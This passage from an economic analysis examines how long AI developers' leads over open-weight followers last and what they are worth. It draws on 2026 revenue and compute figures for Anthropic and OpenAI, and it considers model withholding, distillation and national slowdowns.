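Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $5.65 billion a month (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). These figures don't split compute between research and serving customers. If half went to each, serving customers took 24% of second-quarter revenue, and an extra dollar of sales leaves 76 cents after that compute is paid for. If a new generation of models takes two quarters of research compute at that rate, it costs $5.6 billion.

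The last two columns give the share of Anthropic's third-quarter sales that would have to depend on the lead for it to pay.

| What counts as the cost of the lead | $K$ | Three-month lead | Eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the extra cost over imitating, at Mansfield's average ratio | $2.0 billion | 15% | 6% |
| All research compute for one generation | $5.6 billion | 44% | 16% |
| Twice that, to allow for staff and failed projects | $11.2 billion | 87% | 33% |

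The first row applies to a developer that would otherwise copy another developer's model, because copying also costs money. The other rows apply to a developer that would otherwise stop developing models.

Nobody has published the share of sales that depends on being ahead. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. That is best read as an upper limit, since many customers move to the newest version by default and would have paid for the older one. At the low end, Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Almost every entry in the table lies between those two percentages. An eight-month lead probably earns back its cost on any of these assumptions. A three-month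 lead easily covers the cost of imitation, but probably not the cost of a whole generation's research.

The rule also depends on which rival sets $T$. Anthropic's closest competitor is OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on security tests within about three weeks. If the lead lasts one month and the cost is $5.6 billion, Anthropic would need $7.4 billion of monthly sales to depend on the lead, which is more than its entire revenue. A company in that position spends mainly to avoid falling behind. The rule overstates the sales needed, though, because customers don't all leave the day a rival catches up.

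### Revenue, prices and usage

Revenue at the leading companies kept rising while followers stayed within months of them. The first-quarter figure below comes from *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). OpenAI's third-quarter figure comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which also reports growth of nearly 50%, implying second-quarter revenue of about $7 billion.

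| Period in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | – |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | about $7 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Latest annual pace | $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of November) |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out that summer, and neither stopped the growth, though the quarterly growth rate fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

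Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown largely on a weak period for Anthropic's models relative to competitors', when users disliked several Opus releases and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The Information attributes OpenAI's rebound in the same quarter to demand for its newer models and business products. Together, these accounts suggest that customers respond to quality, but that in 2026 they mostly moved between closed American models. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter, which may explain part of the slowdown.

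Growth has probably slowed further since. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a run rate 19% above the third-quarter average. If Anthropic had kept growing at its third-quarter rate, the figure would have been about $90 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat in October and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in those two months and could have taken customers from OpenAI, but so could Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which was ahead of OpenAI on the main index.

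The price of a fixed level of ability fell about 55-fold between March 2023 and February 2025, or about eightfold a year. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $15 for GPT-4o in May 2024. By February 2025, DeepSeek's regular price for V3, which roughly matched GPT-4o, was $1.10. Imitation explains only part of the fall, because OpenAI made the first fourfold cut itself before any open-weight model had matched GPT-4. Cheaper methods and competition among closed developers must explain much of the rest.

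Followers' discounts seem to be shrinking. At its release, R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, while o1 cost $60, a 27-fold difference. In July 2026, Kimi K3 cost about half as much per task as Opus 4.8 and scored slightly higher on the Intelligence Index. Prices per token and costs per task aren't directly comparable, but a buyer had much less to gain by switching in 2026.

Evidence on usage is weaker. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. We can't infer market share from one host's traffic, especially when the two figures are five months apart and OpenAI's excludes ChatGPT. Several Chinese models are also among the most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for API access, but Epoch AI warns that this is misleading because most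 Claude users don't go through OpenRouter.

A large share of tokens can also be a small share of spending. If open-weight models handled half of all tokens at a tenth of the price of closed models, they would account for 9% of spending.

### Whether models become a commodity

A commodity is a product that buyers choose on price because all sellers offer much the same thing. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that AI models will become commodities if open-weight models remain capable enough at a fraction of the cost. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

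Anthropic would be badly exposed. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. But its commitments are mostly fixed. It has agreed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all on compute, including $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. That is well above its current annual revenue. Tully adds that Anthropic can't cancel 70%, by value, of its main infrastructure contracts.

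Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the cost of a task drops enormously once an open-weight model can do it, but that many buyers still pay for the most intelligent model because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

The revenue a lead protects depends on how far behind followers are and how quickly progress makes valuable new work possible. As a rough illustration, suppose each month of progress makes possible new work worth $0.5 billion a month in sales. With an eight-month lag, work worth $4 billion a month is always beyond followers' reach, compared with $1.5 billion for a three-month lag. Halving either the lag or the rate at which valuable new work appears would halve the protected revenue. If progress stopped, that revenue would disappear once followers caught up, and the market would become a commodity market, as some people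 expect.

The leading companies also rely on each model's revenue for less time, because they release new models more often. Cloutier and colleagues find that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since agents became the main use of their models, compared with every 213 days in the GPT-4 period. A leader can therefore sell one or two newer models before an open-weight developer matches the first.

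Access to users, as well as ability, can protect a leader. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning has made contact with real users more valuable. People use Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, for their actual work, and the companies may be able to train directly on the feedback. A follower can't get this feedback from benchmarks or a rival's outputs. Interconnects calls this the first clear technical area in which closed developers can dominate, but doesn't measure the advantage.

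Anthropic's customers from a year earlier also now spend about nine times as much, based on the net revenue retention of about 900% that Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. But loyalty can help followers as well. Lambert says that companies often set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough, so a leader may not win back a task after losing it. And a company with its own customers doesn't need the leader's model. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models.

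Low prices may hurt the followers first. In mid-2026, Interconnects predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of the year, and that the effects on their models would be visible three to nine months later. If that happens, the lack of funding will widen their lag regardless of their access to teacher models.

So far the evidence favours the view that buyers keep paying for the newest ability. Anthropic's margin, adjusted for stock pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, but Nolan attributes this largely to expensive short-term compute. However, a lead can bring high revenue without bringing profit. The second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one in the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). OpenAI's adjusted losses widened, and it remains far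 from profitable (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Total spending on AI also grew so fast in 2026 that leaders and followers could both gain, so a year of slow growth would be a much better test of a lead's value.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues describe access and performance effects that suggest how a leader can keep its advantage even as its old abilities become cheap. By the time better efficiency lets a developer with a moderate budget reach a given capability, the biggest spender has used the same gains to move well past it.

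The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores gives the same result. If a score rises as $S = k\ln F + b$, where $F$ is training compute and $b$ measures the quality of the methods, then the gap between a leader and a follower using the same methods is

$$S_L - S_G = k \ln \frac{F_L}{F_G}$$

When both sides use the same methods, the methods term cancels out of the gap between them. A leader with ten times the compute is 0.39 points ahead on Ho and colleagues' scale, using their average slope of 0.168, however much the shared methods improve. The gap changes only if relative compute changes or one side has methods the other lacks.

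The value of a lead depends on the task. In some tasks, such as converting PDFs into clean text, a better model adds little once followers' models are good enough. In others, such as defending a network against an attacking model, the stronger side wins, so the leader's advantage can last as long as the gap does, even if all the models have improved enormously. Pilz and colleagues also conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover dangerous capabilities first and that many others will have them later.

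### Holding models back

A leader can block distillation by not selling access to its model. Epoch AI expects that leaders could keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. Withholding or restricting access makes less commercial sense than it seems to.

Suppose a follower needs 12 months after the leader finishes a model to match it by its own training, or six months after release if it can use the outputs. The leader then chooses how long to wait before release:

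| Months held back | Follower matches it, months after completion | Months as the only seller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Never released | 12 | 0 |

Delaying release lengthens the time that only the leader has the ability, but never extends its time as the only company selling it. A delay of more than six months shortens the leader's time as the only seller. If the follower's own training during the delay also makes later distillation faster, even a short delay shortens that time.

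If Anthropic had held every model back for six months, up to $13.6 billion, or 80% of its third-quarter revenue, would have been at risk. Most customers would presumably have bought its older models instead, but only if competitors had also held back. Competitors didn't do so when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 was soon on sale.

A better reason to hold a model back is to use it internally. Anthropic warns investors in its updated filing that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Rijo reports. Mowshowitz sees AI that improves AI as the core of the company's business plan, and notes that Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If a better model makes research 10% faster, eight months of exclusive use adds less than a month of progress. If it doubles the speed, it adds eight months, and the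 break-even rule above leaves out most of the lead's value.

Secrecy makes it harder for everyone else to learn about a model. Customers, researchers and governments learn much of what they know about a model by using it, and outside testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Published lags would also become less informative, since they compare models that people can use. Mowshowitz says Anthropic is willing to have embedded evaluators on its own initiative, which would help outsiders learn about unreleased models if the evaluators could publish what they found.

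Re-pretraining needs none of the leader's outputs, so a leader can't stop it by refusing to sell access to its model, as the case of GPT-2 showed. Keeping methods secret raises a follower's costs, but followers learn from the announcement alone that the goal is achievable. Governments can still make re-pretraining harder by restricting access to chips. The more of a follower's progress comes from its own training, the less a leader gains from withholding models and the more the outcome depends on compute.

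### If the leading country slowed down

Governments care about a lead for security as well as for money. Researchers measured the lag between countries while both sides were developing models as fast as they could, so it doesn't show how long a lead would survive a slowdown. People sometimes infer that if China is six months behind, the United States could pause for six months and still be level, but that depends on how fast China advances during the pause.

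If the leader is $\Delta$ points ahead, slows to $m_F$ points a year, and the follower gains $m_G$ points a year, the follower draws level after

$$t = \frac{\Delta}{m_G - m_F}$$

years, provided that it is the faster of the two. The table starts from a gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the average for open-weight models in early 2026. A rate of 14 points a year is close to Moonshot's recent pace.

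| Leader's points a year | Follower's points a year | Months until level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 14 | 6.9 |
| 0 | 7 | 13.7 |
| 7 | 14 | 13.7 |
| 7 | 10 | 32 |
| 7 | 7 | Never |

The follower might well slow down too, because it would have no stronger models to distil from, no new methods to copy and no new demonstrations of what is possible. Distillation could still bring it close to the leader's last released model, but going further would depend mostly on its own research. The follower's progress should slow sharply as it approaches the leader if distillation accounts for much of today's short lag, but could continue at nearly the same pace if its own training accounts for most of it. The unresolved dispute about distillation therefore matters more for a slowdown than for the present race.

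The follower might also speed up. Following is cheap while someone else pays for the exploration, but a government that saw a chance to take the lead could decide to fund exploration itself. Chip supply would limit how much the follower could speed up. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap between the two countries was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It was much less certain about the longer run, when China may make more of its own chips. It also quotes Tang Jie, whom it identifies as the head of Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap may be widening.

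Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would have to worry about OpenAI long before any follower, and its lead over OpenAI may be only weeks.

Other countries would also have trouble telling whether a slowdown was real. From outside, a developer that stops releasing models but keeps training them looks much like one that has stopped training. Benchmarks of public models wouldn't show the difference, so a rival government would need evidence from inside the companies or their data centres before it could safely slow down in return.
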